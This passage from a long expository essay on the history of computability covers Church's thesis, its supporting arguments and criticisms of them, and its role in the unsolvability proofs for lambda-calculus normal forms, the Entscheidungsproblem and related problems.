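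Sieg studied the letters that Church exchanged with Paul Bernays between December 1934 and August 1937, and gives what he calls tentative answers. He offers "Why Church needed Gödel's recursiveness for his Thesis" as an alternative title for *Step by Recursive Step*. This is compatible with the footnote if Church needed recursiveness to defend the thesis rather than to prove the theorems. Gödel had already used recursion to describe the steps of formal proofs, and Church's defence relies on a similar description. Still, Gödel's rejection is the best documented of these motives, and Church gave nothing up by acting on it because the definitions are equivalent.

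### Why the two classes coincide

Suppose first that a formula F lambda-defines a function. One can then calculate its value for m by general recursive functions on Gödel numbers:

1. Form the Gödel number of F(m), with the numeral for m as the argument.
2. List the Gödel numbers of all the formulas into which the rules transform F(m).
3. Search the list for the first formula in normal form.
4. Work out which number that numeral stands for.

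Each step is recursive because the rules change a formula in a fixed way that arithmetic on its Gödel number can reproduce. The search always succeeds because F lambda-defines a function that has a value for every m. It can't find a wrong numeral because a formula has only one normal form. Church outlines this proof in his paper and says that he and Kleene found the theorem independently at about the same time.

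For the other direction, recall that by the normal form theorem every general recursive function consists of primitive recursive functions and one unbounded search. It is therefore enough to lambda-define these. Composition is simple, since one applies one formula to the result of another. For primitive recursion one can use triples again. Let h be the function with h(1) = a and h(n + 1) = g(n, h(n)). Start from (1, a, a) and repeat the step

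(n, v, w) → (n + 1, g(n, v), v).

After n rounds the third member is h(n), and the numeral for n takes care of the repetition. The factorials, for instance, have a = 1 and g(n, v) = (n + 1) × v. The triples are then (2, 2, 1), (3, 6, 2) and (4, 24, 6), with 1, 2 and 6 in third place. (To fit the normal form theorem, which includes 0, Kleene let Church's first numeral stand for 0, the second for 1 and so on.)

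Numerals cannot control an unbounded search, because the number of rounds is not known in advance. But a formula in the lambda-calculus can take a copy of itself as an argument, as λx[x(x)](λx[x(x)]) does, and pass the copy on to the next round. Kleene constructed a formula that tests a number k, yields k if the test succeeds, and otherwise yields the same formula applied to k + 1. He named it the "perpetual motion function" because it runs forever if no number passes the test.

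### The argument from agreement

Church immediately took the equivalence as further evidence that the two definitions cover everything calculable, because they were so different and, in his view, "equally natural". Turing machines soon provided another equivalent definition, and more followed.

Emil Post's normal systems, which he published in 1943, operate on strings of letters. Each rule removes a specific string from the front of a word and adds another at the end, and applying the rules repeatedly generates a set of words. *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem from Davis's 1950 dissertation that the sets normal systems generate are exactly the recursively enumerable sets.

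Andrei Markov's algorithms of 1951 also rewrite strings. Each is an ordered list of replacements, and at each step one uses the first that applies, at the leftmost possible place. With numbers written as strokes, the single instruction "delete +" adds 2 and 3 by turning 11+111 into 11111.

The register machines that John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis described in 1963 are closer to electronic computers. Such a machine has a finite number of registers, each of which holds a natural number of any size. Its instructions can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it, or choose the next instruction according to whether it holds 0. To add the number in register B to the one in A, the machine takes 1 from B and adds 1 to A until B holds 0.

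All these definitions yield the same functions of whole numbers as Church's two. How strongly this supports the thesis depends on how independent the definitions are. The first agreement, between general recursion and lambda-definability, is the most impressive because the two had different origins. General recursion grew out of the equations for addition and multiplication, whereas Church devised the lambda-calculus for logic, and even he doubted that subtracting 1 could be defined in it. The later definitions are weaker evidence because their inventors knew which class of functions they had to match. Post is a partial exception, since he had worked on normal systems in the early 1920s, long before the others.

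Much of the agreement also has a common explanation. Kleene's proof of the normal form theorem needs only a primitive recursive test of whether each step in a derivation is correct, and Kleene remarks that the same method works directly for the other definitions. Substituting in a formula, rewriting a string and adding 1 to a register are all simple enough to test this way. So these systems can yield only general recursive functions, and another system with equally simple steps provides hardly any new evidence.

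The logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that the support for Church's thesis does not lie in these equivalences. "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" he asked, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The simple steps are an obvious place to look for such an error. If a person could carry out by rote some step that no general recursive function can imitate, every definition on the list would omit it, and the definitions would still agree. Definitions have agreed on too narrow a class before. Several patterns of recursion that Péter studied define the same functions as primitive recursion, which do not include Ackermann's function.

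Defenders can reply that diagonalisation exposed the gap in that case but does not work against the general recursive functions. They can also cite Gödel's observation in 1946 that a stronger formal system lets one prove more but not compute more. He considered general recursiveness the first successful "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion". These replies show that the class is unusually stable, but they don't fully answer Kreisel, because the stronger systems Gödel had in mind also proceed by recursively checkable steps.

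Elliott Mendelson put the objection more mildly in 1990. He called the argument from agreement "not conclusive", since all the equivalent notions might define something related to effective computability but not identical with it. His assessment seems fairer. The agreement makes it very unlikely that the limits of the class result from a quirk of one notation, which was a serious possibility in early 1934, when lambda-definability was the only candidate. But it does not rule out a mistake that all the definitions share. Gödel evidently judged the agreement insufficient in 1936, though Davis told Kleene in 1979 that he thought the equivalences had later helped Turing's arguments persuade Gödel.

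### The inductive argument

In 1932 and 1933, Kleene found that every calculable function he tried was lambda-definable, and this experience became a general argument for the thesis. In his 1952 survey, he divided the argument into two parts. Every effectively calculable function that anyone has investigated has turned out to be general recursive, and so has every function obtainable from general recursive functions by a known effective operation. The second part is stronger because a single operation, such as definition by cases or unbounded search, covers infinitely many functions.

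The evidence has grown since then, but only somewhat. Electronic computers have run an immense number of programs without producing a function that is not general recursive. This result was almost inevitable, because their designers built them to carry out the kind of instruction that a Turing machine can imitate. Methods that people devised without such a limit in mind are more informative.

Church's logic shows how this kind of evidence can fail. He had proposed to judge the logic by whether long use produced contradictions, and one appeared within two years. The thesis has now lasted ninety years. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, who made the same comparison after seventy years, pointed out that Newtonian mechanics had lasted much longer before physicists found it inadequate. They also cited the discovery of Ackermann's function.

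Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, thought that the inductive argument could not settle the matter, because "some genius" might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". Kleene's list of operations can't rule this out, since it contains only the known ones. Some new sorts of calculation have already appeared, such as parallel algorithms, which carry out many steps at once, and interactive ones, which receive further input while they run. Gurevich observed in 2012 that Turing machines can simulate the input-output behavior of both synchronous parallel and interactive sequential algorithms.

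The comparison with physics also slightly understates the case for the thesis. Nature may behave in ways that no physicist has imagined, but any new kind of calculation would still need the four marks of an effective method. Showing that every function calculable by such a method is general recursive requires an analysis of what a person following instructions can do, which Turing attempts in his direct argument.

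## Church's two arguments that no calculable function is left out

Church supported his thesis with two arguments in addition to the agreement of definitions. In section 7 of his 1936 paper, he considered defining an effectively calculable function as one whose values an algorithm produces, or as one whose values we can prove in a system of logic. He argued that neither definition would admit a function that is not general recursive. In both cases he divided a calculation into steps and showed that if the steps are recursive, so is the function.

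### Calculation as a series of expressions

Church describes an algorithm for a function F as a method that yields a finite sequence of expressions for each positive integer n. One can calculate the first expression from n, and each later one from n and the expressions before it. After obtaining the last expression, one can tell that the calculation is over and work out F(n).

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits this description. Kleene cites Euclid's *Elements*, written about 330–320 BC, for early examples of algorithms. Let F(n) be the greatest common divisor of n and 30. The method starts with the pair (n, 30) and replaces each pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder when a is divided by b. It stops when the second member is 0, and the first member is then the answer. For n = 84 the pairs are (84, 30), (30, 24), (24, 6) and (6, 0), so F(84)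 = 6.

Church then turned the steps into arithmetic by coding each series of expressions as one number, the product of successive primes raised to the Gödel numbers of the expressions. The number for the empty series is 1. He defined two functions, G and H, of n and x. If x is the number of an unfinished calculation for n, G(n, x) is the Gödel number of the next expression. If x is the number of the finished calculation, G(n, x) is 10, and for any other x it is 1. H(n, x) equals G(n, x), except that it is F(n) where G(n, x) is 10.

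| Series with the number x | G(84, x) | H(84, x) |
|---|---|---|
| empty (x = 1) | number of (84, 30) | the same |
| (84, 30) | number of (30, 24) | the same |
| (84, 30), (30, 24) | number of (24, 6) | the same |
| (84, 30), (30, 24), (24, 6) | number of (6, 0) | the same |
| all four pairs | 10 | 6 |
| anything else | 1 | 1 |

The number 10 can serve as a stop signal because it is not the Gödel number of any expression.

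If G and H are general recursive, F is too. Church called the proof straightforward and left it out, but it is short:

1. Let s(n, 0) = 1, the number of the empty series.
2. To get s(n, k + 1), multiply s(n, k) by the (k + 1)th prime raised to the power G(n, s(n, k)). Then s(n, k) is the number of the first k expressions in the calculation for n.
3. Search for the least k such that G(n, s(n, k)) = 10.
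4. For that k, F(n) = H(n, s(n, k)).

The definition of s is a primitive recursion on k. The search is unbounded, but it always succeeds because an algorithm always ends. Church had proved earlier in the paper that such a search, applied to general recursive functions, yields only general recursive functions.

Church needed two assumptions to conclude that every function with an algorithm is general recursive. One is that "calculate", in his description of an algorithm, means that G and H are effectively calculable, so a single method must yield the right expression for every n and at every stage. Without this requirement the description would have no content, because for any single n the first expression is just a string of symbols, and anyone who happens to know the string can write it down. Church added in a footnote that without this interpretation, or a similar one, it would be hard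 to give the notion of an algorithm "any exact meaning at all".

The other assumption is that G and H, being effectively calculable, are general recursive. For Euclid's method this can be proved, because finding remainders and coding a series of pairs are primitive recursive. Church needed the assumption for all the algorithms that nobody had examined, and there it is his thesis applied to G and H instead of F. Church attached the footnote to the assumption about uniformity, which is much easier to accept, though Szabo takes it as a sign that Church knew the assumption about G and H was weak.

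Suppose a calculable function F is not general recursive. An algorithm that produces one expression for each n, the numeral for F(n), fits Church's description, because by hypothesis one can calculate F(n) from n. But G(n, 1) is then the Gödel number of the numeral for F(n), so assuming that G is general recursive amounts to assuming that F is. The argument can persuade a doubter only if the steps are simple enough that there is some independent reason to think them recursive, and Church set no limit on how much a single step may do.

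### Calculation as proof

One can also think of a calculation as a proof of an equation. The twenty-line derivation of A(2, 1) = 5 is a proof in a system whose axioms are the three equations for A and whose rules are substitution and replacement. Church generalised from systems like this to any symbolic logic that has numerals, an equals sign and a notation for applying a function to an argument. He called a function F calculable within the logic if the logic has an expression f such that f(m) = n is a theorem exactly when F(m) = n.

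The theorems of a logic are its axioms and whatever follows from them by finitely many applications of the rules of inference. Church allowed infinitely many axioms and even infinitely many rules, but he thought that a logic could not serve its usual purpose unless people could use it effectively. (A proof would not convince anyone if people could not tell whether its steps follow the rules.) He therefore laid down four requirements and said how he would interpret them.

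| Requirement on the logic | Church's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Each rule is an effectively calculable operation | Each rule is a recursive operation on Gödel numbers |
| One can effectively list the rules | One recursive function gives the result of applying the nth rule to any finite series of formulas |
| One can effectively list the axioms | The axioms are recursively enumerable |
| One can effectively match numbers with numerals | The relation between a number and its numeral is recursive |

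Church took these conditions in substance from Gödel's 1934 lectures. Gödel's conditions were stricter, since he required the relation between a formula and the formulas from which it immediately follows to be primitive recursive.

Once we accept the right-hand column, we can prove that F is general recursive. A general recursive function can list all the theorems of the logic, beginning with the axioms and repeatedly applying the rules to what is already on the list. To find F(m), we search the list for an equation between f(m) and a numeral. The search finds the right value because the true equation is a theorem and no false equation of this form is. Conversely, every general recursive function is calculable in the logic if the logic is strong enough, as Deutsch and Marshall note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

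Church concluded cautiously that neither of two methods "which naturally suggest themselves" gives a more general definition of effective calculability. The argument about logic establishes his thesis only with the further premise that every effectively calculable function is calculable in some logic. Church did not state this premise in the paper, but he did in a letter the following year.

### The stumbling block

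Gandy called Church's reasoning about logics the "step-by-step" argument. Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher and historian of logic, calls the assumption that the steps must be recursive "Church's central thesis". In a passage of *Step by Recursive Step* that Deutsch and Marshall quote, Sieg complains that "the crucial interpretive step is not argued for at all" and calls it the "real stumbling block". Elsewhere Sieg described the reasoning as "semi-circular", and Szabo calls it "subtly circular".

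Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church-Turing thesis, detects "an air of jiggery-pokery" in Church's reasoning but thinks calling it "semi-circular" is too harsh. Church would have begged the question if he had defended his interpretation by citing his thesis, but he did not. He gave hardly any defence. He remarked that the rules of known systems such as *Principia Mathematica* are recursive, and for other systems he simply announced how he would interpret "effectively calculable". Copeland concludes that a crucial step lacks adequate support.

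Deutsch and Marshall see nothing circular or otherwise deficient in the claim that if the theorems of a logic are recursively enumerable, then the functions calculable in it are general recursive. That claim is true, but Sieg's complaint is about its condition, that the theorems are recursively enumerable. Deutsch and Marshall also point out that Hilbert and Bernays gave a similar argument, and say that Sieg does not speak of a stumbling block there. But he did in 2009, in a remark that Szabo quotes, where he wrote that Hilbert and Bernays's analysis "does not overcome the major stumbling block" either.

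The charge of circularity is stronger than Copeland allows. We can repeat the trick with the one-expression algorithm by taking a logic that has every true equation f(m) = n as an axiom. If F is effectively calculable, we can effectively list these axioms, but they are recursively enumerable only if F is general recursive. So anyone who doubts the thesis has the same reason to doubt Church's interpretation. Church did prove, without any interpretation, that any calculation of a calculable function that is not general recursive would have to include a non-recursive step. This is useful because single steps are easier to examine than whole calculations.

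Gandy's version of the worry was that somebody might one day discover an entirely new kind of rule of proof, with "(irreducible) steps which were not recursive". The word "irreducible" excludes steps, like those in the two tricks, that hide a longer calculation.

Logicians know rules that are not recursive. One, the omega-rule, lets us conclude that every number has a property from the infinitely many premises that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it and so on. With this rule one can prove every truth of arithmetic, and so all the values of some functions that are not general recursive. But nobody can go through infinitely many premises, so such a proof is not a calculation, and Church's rules apply only to finite series of formulas. Gandy's new rule would have to be one that a clerk could apply by rote to finitely many formulas, but whose results no general recursive function could reproduce. Such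 a rule is hard to imagine, but Gandy asked how anyone could make "unassailable predictions about the future development of mathematics". He answered that Turing had shown how, by analysing what a person can do when calculating.

### Church's letter to Pepis

Church soon had to answer someone who rejected the thesis. The Polish logician Józef Pepis had submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in which he claimed that there must be effectively calculable functions that are not general recursive. In a letter of 8 June 1937, from which Deutsch and Marshall print a long extract, Church replied that Pepis did not seem to appreciate what would follow from the construction of such a function. He argued as follows:

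1. If a function f is effectively calculable, then for every positive integer a there is a positive integer b such that one can give a valid proof of f(a) = b.
2. Suppose that f is not general recursive and that *Principia Mathematica* is omega-consistent. Then, however one defines f in *Principia*, there is some a for which no equation f(a) = b is provable there.
3. The same is true of the proposed extensions of *Principia*, of every form of Zermelo's set theory, and of every other system of logic known to Church.
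4. So the discovery of an effectively calculable function that is not general recursive would imply "the discovery of an utterly new principle of logic".

Omega-consistency is slightly stronger than consistency. An omega-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property.

Church thought that if he and Pepis disagreed about the first premise, their ideas of effective calculability were too different for any discussion. The premise requires only that a proof of each value be possible, not that a clerk who follows the method know how to prove the method correct. A written record of the calculation, together with the instructions, is already close to a proof of the value.

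The letter makes a better case than the paper because Church no longer had to interpret anything. The rules of *Principia* and of set theory are explicit, and one can check that they are recursive. But he no longer claimed to cover every possible logic, so he did not exclude Gandy's new rule. He did show that a critic would have to discover more than a new axiom. Logicians do propose new axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent system of the usual kind leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. But if the rules are recursive, adding an axiom, or even a recursively enumerable set of axioms, leaves the theorems recursively enumerable, and Church's proof applies again. Pepis would have needed a new form of inference. Church was clearly aware that somebody might suggest one, but according to Deutsch and Marshall he did not regard its discovery as a real possibility.

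### Turing's second argument

Turing gave three arguments for his own thesis in 1936, labelled I, II and III. Argument II resembles Church's argument about logics, but it uses one particular logic, Hilbert's calculus for first-order logic. Turing described it as a proof that two definitions are equivalent, "in case the new definition has a greater intuitive appeal".

The definitions concern infinite sequences of digits, not functions. By Turing's original definition, a sequence is computable if a Turing machine can print its digits one after another. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on a paper tape divided into squares, following a finite table of instructions. By the new definition, a sequence is computable if, for each place in it, Hilbert's calculus proves a formula that gives the digit in that place. Turing showed that a machine can find all the provable formulas of the calculus,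 so it can get each digit by going through them until it reaches the one that gives that digit. He also proved the converse, that every sequence a Turing machine can print is computable by the new definition.

Copeland prefers this argument to Church's because Turing did not need to assume anything about unspecified rules. One can see from the rules of Hilbert's calculus that a machine can apply them. Oddly, Kleene omitted argument II from his 1952 survey of the evidence, although he gave five pages to argument I.

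The difference from Church is smaller than it looks, since Church could have restricted his own argument to *Principia*, whose rules he knew to be recursive. Either restriction comes at a price. Turing's proof tells us what people can calculate in Hilbert's calculus, but it bears on calculation in general only if every calculation can be carried out in that calculus. Turing did not claim to have proved this, and he said that all arguments for his thesis were bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". (Saul Kripke later defended the missing premise.)

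### Rule-governed evaluation

Hilbert and Bernays returned to a general definition in 1939, in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (Foundations of Mathematics). They defined calculable functions as those with a *regelrecht*, or rule-governed, evaluation, which means that one can derive each value in a formal system that meets three conditions. The most important is that a primitive recursive test can determine whether a given series of formulas is a proof of a given formula. They worked out the idea in a calculus that contains only equations, with no symbols for "not", "and" or "all", much like the one in Gödel's 1934 lectures.

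Copeland's entry says that the functions with a rule-governed evaluation coincide with the "(primitive) recursive functions", but the word "primitive" must be a mistake. Szabo distinguishes the test for proofs, which is primitive recursive, from the functions, which are recursive in the general sense. For example, Ackermann's function is not primitive recursive, although a primitive recursive test can check the derivation of each of its values.

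How Hilbert and Bernays used their definition supports the same conclusion. They gave a new proof that no method decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable, although in their first volume (1934) they had still assumed that such a method existed. If their definition had covered only the primitive recursive functions, the proof would have left open whether a more complicated calculable function, such as one that grows like Ackermann's, could decide provability. The mistake probably comes from the older usage, in which "recursive" alone meant primitive recursive.

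Szabo agrees with Sieg that Hilbert and Bernays left the stumbling block in place but put it "in plain view", since they stated as an explicit condition what Church had introduced as an interpretation. They did improve on Church in one respect, because their condition on proofs is much narrower than his and does not simply restate the thesis. Church required each step to be general recursive, the same property he wanted to establish for the whole calculation. If a series of formulas fails Hilbert and Bernays's condition because one step is too complicated, one has to divide that step into smaller ones. Whether this is always possible depends on what people do when they calculate. Hilbert and Bernays did not discuss that question or mention Turing, who had discussed it three years earlier.

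### Why a stronger logic calculates nothing new

Church's argument about logics also explains a remark Gödel made in a short 1936 paper on the length of proofs. Gödel considered formal systems of increasing order. The lowest deals with numbers, the next also with sets of numbers, the one after that also with sets of such sets, and so on. Each system proves theorems that the ones below it cannot. But every function calculable in a higher system is already calculable in the lowest, so Gödel called calculability "absolute".

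Suppose a function is calculable in one of the higher systems. The rules of that system are recursive, so by Church's argument the function is general recursive, and one can derive each of its values from a finite set of equations. These derivations need only substitution and replacement, so the lowest system can reproduce them. A higher system may still provide much shorter proofs, or prove that a function has a value for every argument when the lowest system can only derive the values one at a time.

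In the 1946 remark about an "absolute definition", which Copeland quotes, Gödel contrasted computability with demonstrability and definability, which logicians had been able to define only relative to a given language. Whether a sentence is provable depends on the system. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency, but set theory can prove it.

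## What the thesis adds to a proof of unsolvability

The unsolvable problem in the title of Church's 1936 paper is to tell whether any given formula of the lambda-calculus has a normal form. According to Church, Kleene suggested the problem to him in about 1932. Kleene also asked how to tell whether one formula converts into another, meaning that the rules, used forwards or backwards, transform the first into the second.

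A test for whether a formula has a normal form would have settled Fermat's Last Theorem in 1936. With Kleene's "perpetual motion function" one can write a formula that searches all positive integers x, y and z and all exponents n greater than 2, and stops only if it finds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. This formula has a normal form exactly if the theorem is false. Church remarked that the test would settle most of the familiar unsolved problems of number theory in the same way, and found it "hardly surprising" that no such test exists.

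### The diagonal proof

Church's Theorem XVIII rules out a general recursive test for normal forms. He gave a full proof and then an informal outline, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method tells, for every formula, whether it has a normal form.
2. Then one can also tell whether a formula converts into a numeral. If it has no normal form, it does not, because numerals are in normal form. If it has one, one calculates it and looks.
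3. List all the formulas that have a normal form as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. This doesn't require the method supposed in step 1. One takes each formula that is already in normal form, generates everything that converts into it, and merges these infinitely many lists into one.
4. Define a function E. To find E(n), apply Aₙ to the numeral for n. If the result converts into the numeral for some m, then E(n) = m + 1. If it converts into no numeral, then E(n) = 1.
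5. By steps 2 and 3, E is effectively calculable. So some formula e lambda-defines it.
6. The formula e has a normal form, because e(1) converts into a numeral, and every part of a formula with a normal form has a normal form too.
7. So e is on the list, say as Aₖ, and e(k) is the same formula as Aₖ(k). If it converts into the numeral for m, then by the definition of E it also converts into the numeral for m + 1, but no formula has two normal forms. If it converts into no numeral, then by the same definition it converts into 1. Both cases are impossible.

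For example, if A₅ is the formula for "add 1", then A₅ applied to 5 gives 6, so E(5) = 7. The method assumed in step 1 leads to a contradiction because it would let us tell where a function has no value, which Kleene could not do when he tried to refute the thesis.

Step 6 is false in most modern versions of the lambda-calculus. Breitner (2011), in *A Mistake in Church's Paper*, thought it was false in Church's version as well. For example, applying λxy[x], which discards its second argument, to λx[x] and then to λx[x(x)](λx[x(x)]), which has no normal form, gives λx[x]. The whole formula therefore has a normal form although one of its parts has none. Christian von Essen, a reader of Breitner's blog, pointed out that Church counts λx[M] as a formula only if x occurs free in M. So λxy[x] is not one of Church's formulas, and Church's proof stands.

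### Where the thesis enters

The outline relies on the thesis in step 5, where "effectively calculable" becomes "lambda-definable". Deutsch and Marshall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call this "a direct appeal to Church's thesis". The full proof does not use the thesis. In it, Church assumes only that a general recursive function H does the testing. General recursive functions also produce the list A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, apply each formula to its numeral, and add 1 to the answer. By the equivalence theorem, each of these functions has a lambda formula, and Church combined the formulas to make e. The contradiction then follows by mathematics alone, but it shows only that no general recursive function can do the testing.

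The full proof does not rule out a test that is effective but not general recursive. Such a test would make E calculable, but there would be no formula for the test from which to construct e, and a function that no formula defines need not produce a contradiction with the list. Only the thesis excludes this possibility. One can apply the same assumption at the start, to turn the supposed method into a recursive function H, or in step 5, or after the full proof, to get from "no general recursive function" to "no method at all".

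The theorem does not imply that there is a formula whose status nobody can discover. If a formula has a normal form, anyone who keeps substituting will find it. So a proof that nobody can determine a particular formula's status would itself determine it, by showing that the formula has no normal form. Church noticed this and asked whether each formula might have its own method, even though there is no general one. He thought the best answer was perhaps that the question has no meaning, because "each" here would refer to "a mere infinite succession of accidents".

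Only the negative answers cause difficulty. Rosser pointed out that the formulas without a normal form are not recursively enumerable. If they were, one could test recursively whether a formula has a normal form by searching their list and the list in step 3 side by side until the formula appeared on one of them.

### From lambda formulas to first-order logic

Church showed that a recursive solution to either of Kleene's two problems would yield one for the other, so no general recursive function decides whether one formula converts into another (Theorem XIX). To apply this result to logic, he first argued that any omega-consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic, such as *Principia Mathematica*, can express statements about conversion, so a decision method for the system would also decide those statements.

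First-order logic has no arithmetic of its own, and for parts of it decision methods were known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* mentions one by Frank Ramsey for formulas that begin with a string of "for all"s and contain no other quantifiers. It also quotes John von Neumann, who suspected in 1927 that no general method existed but admitted that there was "no clue whatsoever" how to prove this. Church gave a proof in a note of two pages, *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936):

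1. Let a(x, y) be the Gödel number of the xth formula in a list of all the formulas into which formula number y converts. This function is general recursive, so a finite set of equations defines it, with the help of some auxiliary functions.
2. Add to first-order logic symbols for 1, for "equals", for adding 1, for a and for the auxiliary functions. Add the equations and two laws of equality as axioms. Call the resulting system L.
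3. If formula number p converts into formula number q, then L proves that there is an x such that a(x, p) = q. If it does not, L must not prove this, and here Church relied on a weak form of omega-consistency that Bernays had established for systems like L in lectures at Princeton that year.
4. So a decision method for L would decide conversion, contrary to Theorem XIX and the thesis.
5. L has only finitely many additional axioms. After replacing the function symbols by symbols for relations, one can join these axioms into a single statement T. Then L proves a statement P exactly if first-order logic proves "if T, then P".
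6. The special symbols in "if T, then P" can now give way to variables, which leaves a formula of pure first-order logic. A decision method for first-order logic would decide all formulas of this kind, and with them L and conversion.

Church added that the problem remains unsolvable even for formulas that begin with three "there is" quantifiers, followed by any number of "for all" quantifiers, and contain no others. Deutsch and Marshall compare his argument to a modern textbook proof that uses a weak theory of arithmetic with finitely many axioms. They say no textbook has yet adopted Church's own version, which uses lambda-conversion.

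Bernays found an error in the note. An axiom such as x = x means that everything is equal to itself, but "if x = x, then P" is about a single x. In the *Correction to A note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Church put "for all x" in front of such axioms. First-order logic cannot express "for all properties", so he replaced the law that equal things have the same properties with a finite set of axioms, including some about the particular functions of L.

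Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a test of whether a formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its predicate symbols, but Church's proof is about provability. In a footnote, he calls the two problems equivalent because Gödel had shown in 1930 that every valid formula is provable. But Bernays also advised Church to distinguish constructive proofs from others, and Gödel's completeness proof is not constructive. According to Deutsch and Marshall, this meant Church could not say he had definitively solved the problem for validity. In a note he added in 1973, he gave a way to solve it without the completeness theorem.

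Church was equally careful about Turing, who had reached the same conclusion independently. In his review of *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church described the result as the unsolvability of the "deducibility problem", in the sense that a certain sequence of 0s and 1s is not computable. Referring to deducibility rather than validity makes no difference to anyone who accepts classical reasoning, since the valid formulas are the provable ones and a test for either would be a test for both.

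### What the thesis does in proofs

The formal result that no general recursive function decides provability would not by itself have answered the people who cared about the problem. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said that if there were mechanical rules for solving all mathematical problems, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Hardy was talking about rules of any kind. Concluding that no such rules exist requires the thesis, and no further work on the formal proof will remove that requirement.

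Logicians also use the thesis to save labour. They describe an algorithm in ordinary language and conclude "by Church's thesis" that the function it calculates is general recursive. Hartley Rogers based a 1967 textbook on this practice. San Mauro traces it to Post in *Church-Turing Thesis, in Practice*, and complains in *The Informal Side of Computability* (2015) that philosophers have paid almost no attention to it.

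A theorem of William Craig's, which Deutsch and Marshall mention, is a typical case. Suppose that a general recursive function lists the theorems of a theory as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. There may be no way to tell whether a given formula is on the list, but the theory still has a set of axioms that one can recognise. These axioms are B₁, "B₂ and B₂", "B₃ and B₃ and B₃", and so on. To test a formula, one checks whether it consists of some number n of copies of a single formula, and if so whether that formula is the nth on the list. There may be more than one way to read a formula as copies, but only finitely many. Many authors then cite the thesis to conclude that the set of axioms is recursive. They could instead write out a recursive definition of the test, which would be tedious but not difficult. Martin Davis wrote his 1958 textbook in the formal way throughout, and so needed the thesis mainly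 for negative conclusions.

In their textbook *Computability and Logic*, George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey call such labour-saving appeals "avoidable or lazy", and contrast them with the unavoidable appeals that take us from a theorem about recursiveness to a conclusion about calculability. IssaRice, in the study notes *Comparison of intuitive notions of computability and proof*, is puzzled that only one kind is avoidable, since the two rely on logically equivalent statements. The lazy appeal uses "if calculable, then recursive", and the proof of unsolvability uses "if not recursive, then not calculable".

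The lazy appeal doesn't need the whole thesis, because Craig's reader can examine the particular method given and prove that it yields a recursive function. Concluding that a problem is unsolvable requires the thesis for all methods, since there is no particular method to examine.

Sometimes the thesis suggests what to prove. Deutsch and Marshall give the example of the formulas of a standard formal language. A clerk can obviously tell a well-formed formula from a jumble of symbols, so by the thesis the set of formulas should be recursive, but the proof can be surprisingly complicated. Once somebody has the proof, the prediction is no longer needed. Until then it is a good reason to keep looking, and a persistent failure to find a proof would count a little against the thesis. (No such failure has occurred with any ordinary piece of syntax.)

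### What became of Church's examples

Church noted that nothing in the statement of his problem distinguishes it from the two problems that open his paper, one about Fermat's equation and the other about three-dimensional manifolds. He wrote that "the temptation is strong to reason by analogy" that other important problems of this kind may also be unsolvable, but the analogy has mostly failed for his own two examples.

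Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem settled the first example. The method, checking whether n is 1 or 2, is trivial, and all the difficulty was in proving that it gives the right answers.

A closed three-dimensional manifold is a space of finite extent, without a boundary, that looks like ordinary space around each point. One can build any such manifold by gluing together the faces of finitely many tetrahedra, and record which parts meet in a table of numbers. Two manifolds are homeomorphic if there is a one-to-one correspondence between their points that is continuous in both directions. Church asked for a complete set of calculable invariants, quantities that agree for two manifolds exactly when they are homeomorphic. He observed that this amounts to finding a method for deciding whether any two manifolds are homeomorphic. Given such a method, one can list all the tables, strike out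 each one that repeats an earlier manifold, and use a manifold's place on the shortened list as its invariant.

A search can again confirm that two descriptions give the same manifold, because a finite series of simple moves on the tetrahedra connects them. Negative answers became possible only with the geometrization theorem, which William Thurston conjectured and Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. By this theorem, one can cut every such manifold in a standard way into pieces that each have one of a few regular geometries. Kuperberg (2015), in *Algorithmic homeomorphism of 3-manifolds as a corollary of geometrization*, shows how to find these pieces by a search and compare them. He credits the idea largely to Thurston and Robert Riley in the 1970s, but the published proofs covered only parts of the problem, and some mathematicians still regarded it as open. He also shows that the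 running time need not exceed a tower of exponentials of some fixed height. For hyperbolic manifolds, the hardest pieces, *The Homeomorphism Problem For Hyperbolic Manifolds I* (2021) gives a method for which a tower of height four is enough.

Kuperberg's theorem covers oriented manifolds, in which no journey can bring a traveller back as a mirror image. He left the others for later work. Church's example has no such restriction, so strictly speaking Kuperberg solved only its main case. Church's suspicion was right in four or more dimensions, since Markov proved in 1958 that the corresponding problem there is unsolvable.

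It was also right about a problem closely related to the Fermat example. In 1900 Hilbert asked, as the tenth problem on his list, for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no general recursive function can do this. They showed that for every recursively enumerable set of numbers there is a polynomial equation, with n as one of its coefficients, that has a solution exactly when n belongs to the set. The Gödel numbers of the lambda formulas with a normal form are such a set, so a recursive test for whether equations have solutions would also decide which formulas have a normal form, contradicting Theorem XVIII.

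Wiles and Kuperberg could answer Church's questions without his thesis, because anyone can follow the methods they justified. But the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem depends on the thesis, because Hilbert asked for a process with a finite number of operations and did not mention recursive functions. A calculable function that is not general recursive would reopen Hilbert's question, though it would not necessarily help anyone solve equations.

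## Turing's analysis and the Church-Turing thesis

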